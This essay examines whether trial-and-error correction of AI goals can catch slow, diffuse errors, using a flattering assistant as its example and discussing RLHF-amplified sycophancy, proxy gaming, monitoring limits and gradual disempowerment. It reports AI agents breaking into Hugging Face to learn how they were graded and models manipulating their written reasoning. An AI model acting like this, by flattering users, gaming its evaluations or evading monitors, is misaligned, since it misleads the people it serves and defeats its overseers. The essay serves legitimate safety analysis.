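# Whether slow, diffuse goal errors undermine the iterative-correction reply to AI risk

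## Correcting AI goals by trial and error, and the errors it may miss

In iterative correction, developers improve an AI system's goals by repeatedly putting it to use, noticing what it does wrong and fixing it. Most engineering works this way, and OpenAI has adopted the practice as a principle for AI. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that if AI advances through a continuous series of systems, developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. Iterative correction is also a common reply to people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. But it may miss errors whose harm comes late, is spread across many people and has no obvious source.

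The argument for catastrophe is that a capable system could have any of a vast number of goals, and few of them are safe, so its goals are likely to be unsafe. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, an entry in an online reference work on AI, pictures an enormous space of possible minds in which all the humans who ever lived make up one tiny dot. A second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states roughly as the absence of any intrinsic relationship between intelligence and final goals. Making a system very intelligent therefore does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that caring about humans in the right way is a narrow target and that a near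 miss is likely to be catastrophic too. In their thought experiment, a superintelligence shares every human value except the love of novelty, and it repeats the same "best" day forever.

The reply is that developers aim an AI system's goals, check the result and aim again, so the goals are not drawn at random. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued against treating goals as random draws in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), and a later forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, supports them with a puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. The chance that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is 1/3 if you pick two points on the rim, 1/2 if you pick a point along a radius, and 1/4 if you pick the chord's midpoint anywhere in the disc. "Random" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure,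 and for AI goals the procedure is training. One commenter objected that almost any way of laying out the space of possible goals leaves friendly ones a tiny share, unless someone adds a lot of very specific information. That seems right, but training is meant to add that information. Counting possible goals is a reason to be unsure about what training produces, and not much more.

Developers probably do not need to give AI systems exactly the right goals. Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that humans differ from one another in their values without disaster, so what matters is whether developers can get close enough, and nobody knows how close that is. Iterative correction further reduces the accuracy needed at first, because a poor first attempt does little damage if there is time for a second. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*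 (2022) quotes the researcher Ben Garfinkel arguing in 2020 that if progress is gradual, people should notice a real problem well before it becomes catastrophic.

### An assistant that flatters

A goal error is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers meant it to pursue. Many goal errors begin when developers train a system on a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. John Wentworth's essay *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) quotes examples from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which reported crimes stand in for crime and reported life satisfaction stands in for a good life. A police force ordered to lower the number of reported crimes can prevent crimes or make them harder to report.

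For chatbots, an important proxy is human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a language model already trained to predict text, and pick the one they prefer. A separate reward model learns to predict these choices and uses them to score answers. Further training then pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. This works because people mostly prefer good answers, but they also like answers that agree with them.

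Suppose, then, that a company builds an assistant to give honest and useful advice, trains it partly on user approval, and ends up with one that flatters slightly too much. It calls a middling business plan promising. It lets a shaky step in an essay pass, and in a quarrel it takes the user's side a little too readily. No single user would report any of this. (The flattery that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in 2025 was far cruder.)

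A faint preference among raters is enough to produce a sycophantic assistant. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies one form of sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief. In its idealised model of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is how hard training pushes towards high scores, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Training increases agreement with the user whenever agreeing answers are over-represented among those that this weighting favours.

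A slight preference among raters can change the model's behaviour substantially. In a hypothetical example, the model agrees with mistaken users 30% of the time before this stage, and raters prefer an agreeing answer to a correction by 52.5% to 47.5%. In the standard statistical model of such comparisons, that preference is a score gap of 0.1. If every agreeing answer has that advantage over every correction, the trained model agrees with mistaken users 41% of the time when β is 5 and 54% of the time when β is 10. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps were common and that behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

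But approval training does not explain all sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, from the raw text predictor to the released product. Every raw model already deferred to a claim placed in the question. The tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the raw models but appeared in every version with later training.

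### The five steps of a correction

Iterative correction removes an error only if people notice a harm, trace it to its cause, decide to act, repair the system and spread the repair.

Errors are easiest to notice where outcomes are recorded. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool from the software company Epic that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. It looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was in effect using diagnoses doctors had already made. The fault came to light in use because hospitals eventually find out who had sepsis. The company behind the flattering assistant has no such record of who got bad advice. It has user ratings, but those make the fault look like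 an improvement. Across two studies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of flattering answers about 9% higher than that of answers without flattery.

Attribution means tracing a harm to the system and the design choice that produced it. If new businesses start failing a little more often, an AI assistant may have contributed by praising weak plans, but so may interest rates or encouragement from the founders' friends. Carlsmith, comparing AI risk with climate change, suggests that harm from AI might be easier to attribute. That is a reasonable expectation when an AI system empties a bank account, but not when it gives slightly worse advice to millions of people who also get advice elsewhere. Even if a researcher traced the failures to the assistant, the developers would still have to find the cause inside it, and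 the results of Yao and colleagues suggest at least two causes from different stages of training.

People can know the cause of a fault and still do nothing. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, governments began giving it high-level attention in the late 1960s, and a scientific consensus formed in the 1980s. Carlsmith uses this history to argue that warnings sometimes fail to produce a solution. Decisions stall when the people who could act gain from the fault, or when they expect a competitor to carry on with it. Both apply to the assistant, since a company that removes the flattery sells a product its users like less. Markets correct many faults, but a commenter on *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth's essay, observed that market feedback works insofar as a fair share of customers can recognise the problem. Hardly any of the assistant's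 customers can.

The repair may treat only the symptom. Carlsmith notes that developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they would detect. Developers who penalise gushing praise could likewise get an assistant that stops gushing but quietly accepts the user's framing of every dispute. Shapira and colleagues derive a better repair, the smallest change to the reward that stops approval training from raising agreement with false beliefs above where it began. This fixes the part of the problem that approval training causes. The deference that Yao and colleagues found in raw models would presumably survive, because it is present before approval training starts.

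Last, the repair has to reach every place where the error does harm. A company that runs the assistant on its own servers can replace the model quickly, but this does not fix copies that other people have downloaded or rival products with the same fault. Nor does it undo a lease that somebody signed because the assistant overpraised their plan. The correction lag is the time from the start of an error until its repair has taken effect everywhere it matters. It includes the months or years before anyone noticed the error, so a developer who fixes faults within a day of hearing about them can still have a very long correction lag.

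The steps run in series, so a failure at any one stops the correction. If each step worked 90% of the time, a round of correction would succeed about 59% of the time. (*Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* uses a similar multiplication to give a rough guess of an 11% chance of success at a much harder job, turning a human-level AI that mostly accepts correction into one that fully does.) But developers get more than one round, and at 59% a round, fewer than 3% of errors would survive four rounds. This is a large part of why trial and error works well in ordinary engineering. The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, but for the flattering assistant they are not. Whatever hid the fault from its users and developers in the first round will hide it again in the second, unless somebody looks in a different way.

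### Delay, spread and severity

A slow error is a goal error whose harm appears long after the behaviour that causes it. A diffuse error is one whose harm is spread thinly across many people or decisions, so that no single case stands out. A sharp miss is an error that produces a distinct event with a recognisable cause.

The delay, spread and severity of a harm are separate properties, and they occur in most combinations. A billing assistant that rounds every charge up by a cent does immediate, diffuse and minor harm. A medical assistant that recommends the wrong dose to one patient may cause a fatal illness twenty years later, which is slow and severe but not diffuse. Leaded petrol, one of Wentworth's examples, was slow, diffuse and severe. Sharp misses can also be minor. "Sydney", an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, behaved erratically in long conversations, and Narayanan and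 Kapoor count it among the failures that were obvious in hindsight and not very consequential.

A diffuse error can do severe harm even if the harm in any one case is small or rare, because severity depends on the total. Suppose people consult the flattering assistant on a billion important decisions a year and it spoils one in ten thousand of them. The result is 100,000 bad decisions a year, yet someone who makes ten important decisions a year would encounter a spoiled one only once every thousand years, on average. The total could understate the damage if the bad decisions compound one another, or overstate it if people learn to discount the praise.

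Delay and spread matter most when they lead to lock-in, a state in which nobody able to undo the error or its effects would accept the losses involved. Carlsmith's drastic example is an AI system with so many hidden copies of itself that people could remove it only by something like shutting down the internet. Lock-in can also be undramatic. If users grew so fond of flattering assistants that they abandoned any honest one, companies would know how to fix the problem but couldn't afford to lose the users.

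### Harms that need no goal error

Some slow harms discussed in the literature on AI risk involve no goal error. OpenAI distinguishes "misaligned AI", whose behaviour departs from human values, instructions or intent, from "societal disruption", which covers growing inequality and shifts in a society's dominant values. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the downsides of AI, if it turns out to be a normal technology, to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies. Suppose that law firms stop hiring juniors because AI systems draft contracts well, and that twenty years later there are too few experienced lawyers. That harm is slow, diffuse and possibly severe, but there is no goal error to correct, because every system did what its developers intended.

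Such cases are relevant to whether AI will turn out well, but they do not by themselves refute the narrower claim that developers can correct an AI system's goals. Writers on both sides sometimes confuse the two, so each argument below is marked by whether it depends on a goal error. The case of the flattering assistant does, as long as its makers want honest advice from it. If they found out about the flattery and kept it because it sells, the assistant would be doing what they now want, and the company would be at fault.

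## The case that diffuse harms are mild and get corrected

An optimist can say that the flattering assistant is just the sort of problem modern societies handle. They collect statistics, they have courts and regulators, and they have competing companies that would like to sell something better. Written out as premises, the argument is this:

1. If an error spreads its harm thinly, each person loses only a little at any moment.
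2. If the losses add up to something large, the total shows in aggregate figures, such as rates of illness or business failure.
3. Harm that comes slowly leaves time to act before it becomes catastrophic.
4. Companies, courts and regulators have reasons to act once they know about the harm.
5. Better AI makes faults easier to find and repair.

If all five premises hold, people will probably correct slow and diffuse errors before the damage becomes catastrophic. Premise 1 is nearly true by definition, but it limits only each person's loss, not the total. The other four premises are empirical.

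Premise 2 is more plausible than it may look, because spreading a harm over many people hides it from each of them but can make it easier to see in statistics. Suppose a million businesses open in a country every year, 20% of them fail within a year, and flattery from AI assistants adds 0.2 percentage points to that rate. No founder could detect the effect. If businesses failed independently of one another, chance would typically move the national rate by only about 0.04 points, so the 2,000 extra failures would stand out. But businesses do not fail independently. A rise in interest rates could move the rate by a whole point, which would make the effect of the flattery very hard to pick out.

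Premise 3 is true of harm that builds up gradually and visibly, like a rising river, but much less clearly true of a slow error. If an assistant gives bad advice about pensions, its users find out when they retire, and by then it may have given the same advice for thirty years.

### Proving a system on minor tasks first

The best-known defence of premises 3 to 5 is Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies but remained tools. They argue that organisations would not give an AI system enough power to cause a catastrophe through a goal error until it had worked reliably on less important tasks. In the usual example of such an error, a system with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make as many as it can. Narayanan and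 Kapoor reply that if a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it.

A system might behave well only until it has enough power to misbehave. Narayanan and Kapoor treat this as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system from the inside, and advances in AI help people detect deception as well as making it possible. They also want most of the protection to be outside the system, such as secure infrastructure and financial controls, so that it works even if the system's goals are wrong.

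Their evidence that companies have reasons to act comes largely from self-driving cars. Waymo has a reputation for caution and leads the field. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which had a notoriously lax safety culture. Cruise fell behind after it lost its licence. In older industries, including steamboats, mining and meatpacking, companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the costs.

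The pattern is believable, though a handful of car companies is a small sample. But a crash and a stolen box of paperclips are sharp errors rather than diffuse ones. A flattering assistant would get good ratings on minor tasks because users like its answers, so an organisation that gave assistants more responsibility as their ratings improved would promote it ahead of an honest rival.

It is also unclear how strictly organisations require evidence that AI is reliable before they adopt it. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that AI is rapidly becoming integral to the core functioning of US critical infrastructure, and that adoption is outpacing the ability to guard against the risks. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They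 wrote after AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

Even so, Kapoor and Narayanan think that such incidents support their view that problems become visible early. The agents' misbehaviour was discovered while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is decent evidence about break-ins, because their victims have every reason to complain, but not much evidence about flattery, since most of its victims are pleased by it.

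### The social media exception

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think diffuse harms are mild. Their Knight First Amendment Institute essay lists harms such as job losses, growing inequality, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press, which they consider more important than the catastrophic risks if AI is a normal technology. They relate their view to the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's distinction between decisive and accumulative existential risks, and judge accumulating harms "unlikely to be existential" but extremely serious. They support this mostly with precedent, particularly the exploitation and harsh working conditions of the Industrial Revolution. That precedent shows that societies can survive a great deal of diffuse harm, but hardly that they corrected it quickly. Most of the harms they list also don't require a goal error, because they come from people and organisations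 using AI for their own ends.

Narayanan and Kapoor discuss one case in which correction has gone badly. Social media companies use AI to choose what each user sees, and people have blamed these systems for many social ills. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the companies arguably paid too little attention to safety, TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendations, market forces were arguably not enough, and regulators were slow. They give two reasons why transport went better. First, when a fault causes a car crash, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Harm from social media is extremely hard to attribute, and the research is still inconclusive and contested. Second, societies have had more than a century to develop safety standards for transport. In the early decades of the car, people did not think safety was the manufacturer's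 responsibility.

A feed that makes its users miserable has a goal error if the company wanted them to enjoy the app, but not if the company only wanted them to spend more time on it.

This exception covers many uses of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Personal advice, tutoring and companionship look much more like social media. They happen in private, people choose them because they enjoy them, and any harm they do mixes with harm from other sources. Even in transport, correction took several decades, which would be a very long time for a technology that changes every few months.

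Premise 4 is weakest here, because most of companies' and courts' reasons to act depend on tracing a harm to its cause. Kapoor and Narayanan want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. That would help a business whose servers an agent had attacked. But someone who opened a café on the assistant's advice and went bankrupt would have to show that they wouldn't have opened it if the assistant had been slightly less encouraging. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor had already named uncertainty about causation as an important limit of liability.

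They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to deal with harm when it comes. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), they say they should have made it clearer that resilience matters for "more diffuse risks" as well as for potentially catastrophic ones. They also note that the popularity of AI companions and some of the harms of sycophancy surprised most observers, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened.

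The surprise is evidence that slow harms are hard to foresee. But people did notice sycophancy, partly through extreme cases in which chatbots seemed to feed users' delusions. An error that does a little harm to most users may do a lot of harm to a few, and those few cases can reveal it. This seems to me a better reason for optimism than aggregate figures, at least where the mild and extreme cases have the same cause.

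Resilience also has the advantage of not needing attribution. If people learn to get a second opinion before they act on an assistant's advice, they lose less to flattery even if nobody finds out which assistants flatter. Resilience makes diffuse harms milder, but it leaves the underlying error uncorrected.

Correction also depends on institutions that can adapt. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and say that institutions need serious reforms to keep serving their purpose. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects on society. If so, slow organisations will delay both the harm and its repair.

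### Hanson on what imperfect agents cost

The economist Robin Hanson is optimistic for a different reason, which concerns the size of the losses. In economics, an agent works on behalf of someone else, the principal. A shopkeeper who hires a manager cannot see everything the manager does, and poor sales might be due to laziness or to the weather. The manager can therefore get more out of the job than the pay it would take to fill it. Economists call this surplus an agency rent. An agent earns it because the principal and rival agents cannot see all that the agent knows and does. Agency failure is the shopkeeper's loss from getting less of what they wanted. An AI system with a goal error is an agent whose aims differ from its principal's, so this argument does depend on a goal error.

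In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson responds to Paul Christiano, who had described a slow catastrophe in which AI systems pursue easily measured proxies until people lose control of where society is going. Hanson argues that losses to imperfect agents grow roughly in proportion to the value the agents produce. Suppose an adviser could be worth 100 to you, but you lose 10% of that to agency failure and keep 90. With an adviser worth ten times as much and the same rate of loss, you would lose 100 and keep 900. You would be worse off than with the first adviser only if you lost more than 91% of the second adviser's value.

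Hanson knows of nothing in the economic literature that supports a rise like that. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when agents can hide more of what they know and do, when information about outcomes is noisy, and when agents can easily coordinate, but they have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, other things being equal. The agents in their models are typically perfectly rational, yet usually earn only modest rents. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and finds it far from obvious that the child would do worse with smarter ones.

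His *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* adds that if one AI-run organisation becomes very capable, governments and courts will probably have similar abilities, so evading the law should not become much easier. This supports premises 4 and 5. But Hanson also observes that more competent systems tend to be larger and more complex, and to lose a larger percentage to agency costs, coordination failures and entrenched designs. He uses this to cast doubt on the idea that AI will lock in whatever values are influential when it arrives. The observation also counts against the view that losses grow only in proportion to value. Entrenched designs are harder to repair too, though a rise to 91% would still be extraordinary.

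Christiano replied that his scenario needs no unusual rents, because AI systems could earn ordinary ones and accumulate them until they had more influence over the future than people did. People might be richer than ever while this happened. Hanson objected that this is an old worry about relative wealth, whereas Christiano had originally described an agency failure, in which machines manipulate people while seeming to help them. Hanson is right about the original description, but Christiano's reply still matters for premise 1, because it means that losses could stay small beside the gains every year and still end in a loss of control.

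Christiano also gave a reversed version of the young monarch example, in which the child is worse off when the neighbouring kingdom gets much smarter advisers, because keeping up then means deferring to advisers on matters the child no longer understands. Under premise 4, competition corrects errors, but in this case it would make people defer more.

Economists' models cannot settle the dispute. In most of them, the principal knows every action open to the agent, which rules out unpleasant surprises. Few include a principal less rational than the agent, although Hanson says agents earn no huge extra rents in the ones he knows of. The results also depend heavily on the details of each model. AI systems are cheap to copy, which should increase competition between them and lower their rents, but complex tasks that are hard to monitor should raise those rents.

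History may be a better guide. Ben Garfinkel has pointed out that since the Industrial Revolution people have pursued more proxies, and pursued them harder, while life has kept getting better. That is a good reason to expect most proxies to do limited damage, unless AI systems pursue them far harder than people could.

Stuart Armstrong objects in *And the AI would have got away with it too if* that economists study agents under strong institutions, which enforce contracts and punish blatant abuse. Agents in politics have often got rid of their principals. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. In the kingdom of Ayutthaya, the chief administrator deposed the ten-year-old king Athitayawong after 36 days. A commenter replied that a list of deposed children shows little unless we know whether advisers depose children more often than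 adults. If they do not, that is some evidence that the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser does not make things worse.

A coup is a sudden, obvious failure, so these cases tell us little about slow, diffuse errors. Armstrong's point about enforcement still applies to such errors. If a contract forbade an assistant to flatter its customer, a court could enforce it only if someone could show a breach. Hanson's list of what makes agency hard includes hidden actions and noisy outcomes, which describe the flattering assistant fairly well. He may be right that intelligence does not make agents worse, but this assistant would be a poor agent at any level of intelligence, because its users cannot easily tell its good advice from its bad.

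### Iterative deployment as company policy

AI developers have turned parts of the optimistic argument into policy. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) set out the company's approach to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI would release less powerful systems first, to minimise situations with only "one shot to get it right". A gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening while the stakes were relatively low, which restates premise 3. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) added that a company can learn only so much in a laboratory. The company would therefore release new systems to a steadily broadening group of people and improve them based on real use.

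OpenAI has kept to this. Its 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, also favours safety methods that become more effective as models become more capable, and cites AI-written critiques that helped people notice flaws. This is a version of premise 5. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) concluded from OpenAI's experience with a long-running model that iterative deployment was valuable, because no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. It called for close monitoring and the ability to pause a system or return to an earlier version.

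OpenAI has never presented the policy as a guarantee. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. In its 2025 statement, it warned that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones, and that the worst failures could mean an irrecoverable loss of human thriving.

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, criticised the 2025 statement, arguing that it subtly tipped the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). This is a critic's interpretation, and OpenAI also writes that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. But a company that did require such evidence would fail to stop any slow error, because the harm from a slow error is never immediate.

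After releasing a system, a developer learns about the harms that people report or monitoring detects. This works well when an agent does something plainly forbidden, and pausing the system then prevents most of the damage. The makers of the flattering assistant could release it to a small group, watch for a month and then widen access, but the praise at each stage would make them more confident in it. They would have to search for the fault deliberately, for example by comparing the advice with what later happened to the people who took it.

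Better AI might help them look, as premise 5 suggests, but OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has doubts about how far monitoring will keep up. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to quantify. To check how its models behave in new situations, OpenAI has counted mainly on monitoring the reasoning they write out as they work. He reports that the company can rely on this less and less, partly because models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Pachocki is hopeful that researchers can improve monitoring, but he thinks no developer has solved the problem well enough to keep scaling up at maximum speed for much longer. He wants confidence in safety to limit how fast companies scale. That rule would slow a developer who had doubts about a system's safety, but a diffuse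 error may never give a developer reason to doubt it.

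## The case that unattributed errors build up past correction

A pessimist can accept most of the optimist's facts. Companies do fix faults that customers complain about, and statistics do reveal some harms that no individual could see. The disagreement is over whether this is enough for an error like the assistant's flattery, and each of the optimist's five premises has an answer:

1. Losses too small to notice can add up to a grave one, for a single person as well as for a society.
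2. Statistics reveal the total only if somebody measures the right thing, and organisations tend to pursue the figures instead of what the figures stand for.
3. Slow harm leaves time to act only if people learn of it before the damage passes a threshold.
4. Companies and governments respond to people whose work, money and votes they need, and AI may make them need people less.
5. Better AI is also better at scoring well on a flawed measure, including the measures that developers use to check it.

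One failed step is enough to stop a correction, but an uncorrected error is not necessarily a catastrophe. The assistant could flatter people for a century, causing some extra cafés to open and fail, and still leave the world much richer. Pessimists therefore also have to show that the harm keeps growing or eventually causes something important to fail, and they have generally been less convincing about this.

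### Harms too small to feel

The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic example of small harms adding up in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). At first, each of a thousand torturers has one victim and presses a button a thousand times. No single press makes a difference the victim can feel, but after a thousand presses the victim is in severe pain. Then the torturers change their routine, and each presses the button once for every victim. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, yet no torturer has made anybody's pain perceptibly worse.

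Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because of its effects on other people even if nobody could ever notice those effects. In his example, a thousand button presses together cause severe pain, though nobody can feel the difference that any single press makes. If no press made any difference, a thousand of them would make none either, so a change in pain can be real even when nobody can feel it.

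The example answers premise 1 of the optimist's argument, because each victim also loses only a little at any moment. The flattering assistant could harm a user in the same way. A user might consult it for ten years about their essays, career and marriage, and each time its praise would distort their judgement too slightly to notice. By the end they might be a much worse judge of their own work than they would otherwise have been.

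Parfit's case shows that this can happen, but it doesn't show that it is common. His button presses all add to the same harm, and none of it wears off between presses. In ordinary life, small harms often fade or cancel out, and a blunt friend or a failed exam can undo much of the effect of flattery.

His victims also know that they are in pain, so they could demand that somebody take the machines away without tracing a particular pain to a particular press. Regulators can likewise ban a type of product without proving which item harmed which customer. Correction can therefore work without detailed attribution, but only if people know that something is wrong, and the assistant's users mostly don't.

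### How trial and error fails

Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* explains how people could remain unaware of a large total harm. He thinks developers can probably fix any problem if they can see it and try again, so people who want to prevent a catastrophe should study the cases where this process fails. Two well-known causes of failure are a sudden jump in what AI systems can do and a system that behaves well to deceive its makers. Wentworth concentrates on more ordinary causes that require neither.

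One reason errors may go uncorrected is that people hide problems when they are rewarded for the absence of visible ones. Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The programmers stop their software from reporting errors, so it fails silently and the dashboard improves while the product gets worse. He thinks RLHF works the same way, because it rewards a model for problems that human raters miss as well as for real improvements. This can happen even if the model isn't clever or deceptive, as long as the raters have consistent blind spots.

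Wentworth calls RLHF "uniquely terrible" among methods of aligning AI. Shapira and colleagues found that approval training can amplify a slight bias among raters, which supports the mechanism behind this claim. But the comparison with other methods seems too strong, because raters catch many faults even though they miss some, and a developer can add other checks, such as testing answers against known facts.

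Wentworth also considers the objection that organisations have always rewarded people for hiding problems, and humanity has survived. He answers that twentieth-century humans had few means of wiping themselves out. This answer is a good reason to worry about the worst hidden fault in a very powerful system, but a weaker reason to think that hidden faults generally grow until they become catastrophic.

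People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks a future language model for a fusion generator cheap enough to build in a garage. The design works, and the owner shares the plans online. It never occurred to the owner to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb. The model would have said yes. (Whether this involves a goal error depends on whether the model's developers meant it to volunteer such warnings.)

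One remedy suggested by Premise 5 is to have an AI system tell people what to ask. Wentworth responds with the example of a medieval lord whose enemy is making gunpowder, which looks to the lord like a strange ritual with dung and charcoal. One AI adviser warns him that the powder will explode, and another tells him that the ritual lets his enemy see distant places. The lord doesn't know enough to decide between them, and he could test the first claim only by following a recipe he doesn't understand. Choosing between human experts is hard for much the same reason. People who know nothing about programming, for example, can rarely tell a good programmer from a bad one. A user who suspects an assistant of flattery could ask a rival assistant for a second opinion, but if the rival also flatters, it will probably agree with the user whether or not the suspicion is correct.

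Finally, the feedback may take decades. A test would have had to run that long on a large scale to reveal the harm from leaded petrol, and in effect this is what happened. Wentworth speculates that some other product could gradually make people more stupid or aggressive, though he doesn't think any specific story of this kind is likely. Such harm would be unusually hard to correct because it would weaken the people who had to notice it. Flattery might do this on a small scale if it made people less willing to hear criticism of the assistant.

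Trial and error can work for one fault and fail for another, which weakens Wentworth's argument because he divides the possibilities into worlds where it works and worlds where it fails. The assistant's makers might correct a wrong date within a day, but take two years to discover the flattery and might never discover that flattered users had become worse negotiators. TheVITAL questions are how many serious faults escape and whether developers can learn to catch more of them. Wentworth's reasoning is a good guide to which problems deserve research, but it does not show how likely those problems are to defeat us.

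Another reply is that developers can learn from experiments before a fault does any harm. Researchers can train a model to have a particular fault and see which methods detect it. They can also ask non-experts to supervise a model on questions that experts can answer, to see what the non-experts miss. The assistant's makers could give it a thousand old business plans with known results, present half of them as the user's own work, and compare the praise. This might take an afternoon, whereas waiting for new businesses to fail would take years.

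Experiments are a good way to expose hidden problems, and they help with slow feedback when a quick test can stand in for the eventual harm. They help less when nobody knows what to look for, because someone has to decide what to measure. A test that lasts an afternoon also can't measure how ten years of praise affect a person. Even when a developer finds a fault in the laboratory, they can still release the product, because nobody is suffering yet and nobody outside is complaining.

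### When the measures come apart

Wentworth takes part of his argument from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), the essay that Hanson was answering. Christiano starts by distinguishing persuasion from help. You can persuade Bob to vote for Alice by trying many messages and keeping the ones that work, but you have no quick result to learn from if you want to help him decide whether voting for Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. Machine learning makes both tasks easier, but it helps much more with persuasion because it can try enormous numbers of strategies when the result is measurable.

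In Christiano's first scenario, people use AI to pursue measurable proxies for what they want, and at first they benefit greatly. But as the systems improve, the easiest ways to raise those measures have less and less to do with what people wanted. Companies increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors who want to do good with their money end up surrounded by advisers who only convince them that they are doing so.

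In Christiano's scenario, iterative correction works as it should for a while, as people notice the problems, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. But society becomes too complex for people to keep doing this by reasoning about it, so they have to hand the job of improving the measures to AI systems too. They have to train those systems on some measurable target, which means the correction is then also optimized for a proxy.

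For example, the flattering assistant's makers might build a second AI system to audit it. If they train the auditor on whether its reports satisfy managers, it may learn to report a reassuring amount of flattery and a plausible plan for reducing it. The pessimist therefore replies to premise 5 that AI can make faults easier to find only if somebody can tell a good audit from one that merely pleases managers.

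There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. People would be getting richer, at least for some time, and educated people would disagree about whether the state of the world was good or bad. The purposes of AI systems might look no worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily. And because appearing prosperous would be one of the things the systems were pursuing, the aggregate figures on which premise 2 relies would become less trustworthy as the problem grew. (Christiano adds a second scenario, in which systems that seek influence cause a sudden breakdown.)

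This scenario depends on goal errors when people wanted good products but trained AI systems on sales, though not when a company's owners wanted profit by any means and got it.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* objects that earlier advances in optimisation did not end this way. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, a practical and very successful way to find the best solution to a large class of problems. He also used it to plan his own diet, and promised to eat whatever the computer recommended. The first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the computer recommended 200 stock cubes a day. He gave up after several more attempts and followed a common-sense diet.

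The story is a good example of people abandoning a bad measure, but Dantzig noticed the error because nobody can drink 500 gallons of vinegar. If the computer had given him an appetising diet slightly short of one vitamin, he might have eaten it for years and blamed his tiredness on his work. Christiano worries about results that look good, whereas precedents like this one support the view that people correct absurd results.

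Christiano gives reasons to expect measures to diverge from what people want and to become harder to improve, but he doesn't estimate how fast either will happen. If people improved their measures faster than AI systems learned to exploit them, his first stage could last indefinitely. There would be many bad proxies, and people would constantly repair them, much as they do now.

### Losing the power to insist on a correction

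Premise 4 assumes that people can make companies and governments act. In 2025, Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues argued that people could lose this power gradually without any AI system trying to take it. They called this process gradual disempowerment. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes their argument at length and defends it in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because they are needed, since no economy or government has ever been able to run without human work and thought. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen what happens without it.

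If AI systems do most of the work, people lose the influence that comes from being needed, which also weakens the influence they exert deliberately. People without wages have less to spend, so companies care less about what they want, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Each loss makes the others worse. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of that money on changing laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Eventually, people might not control enough resources to survive.

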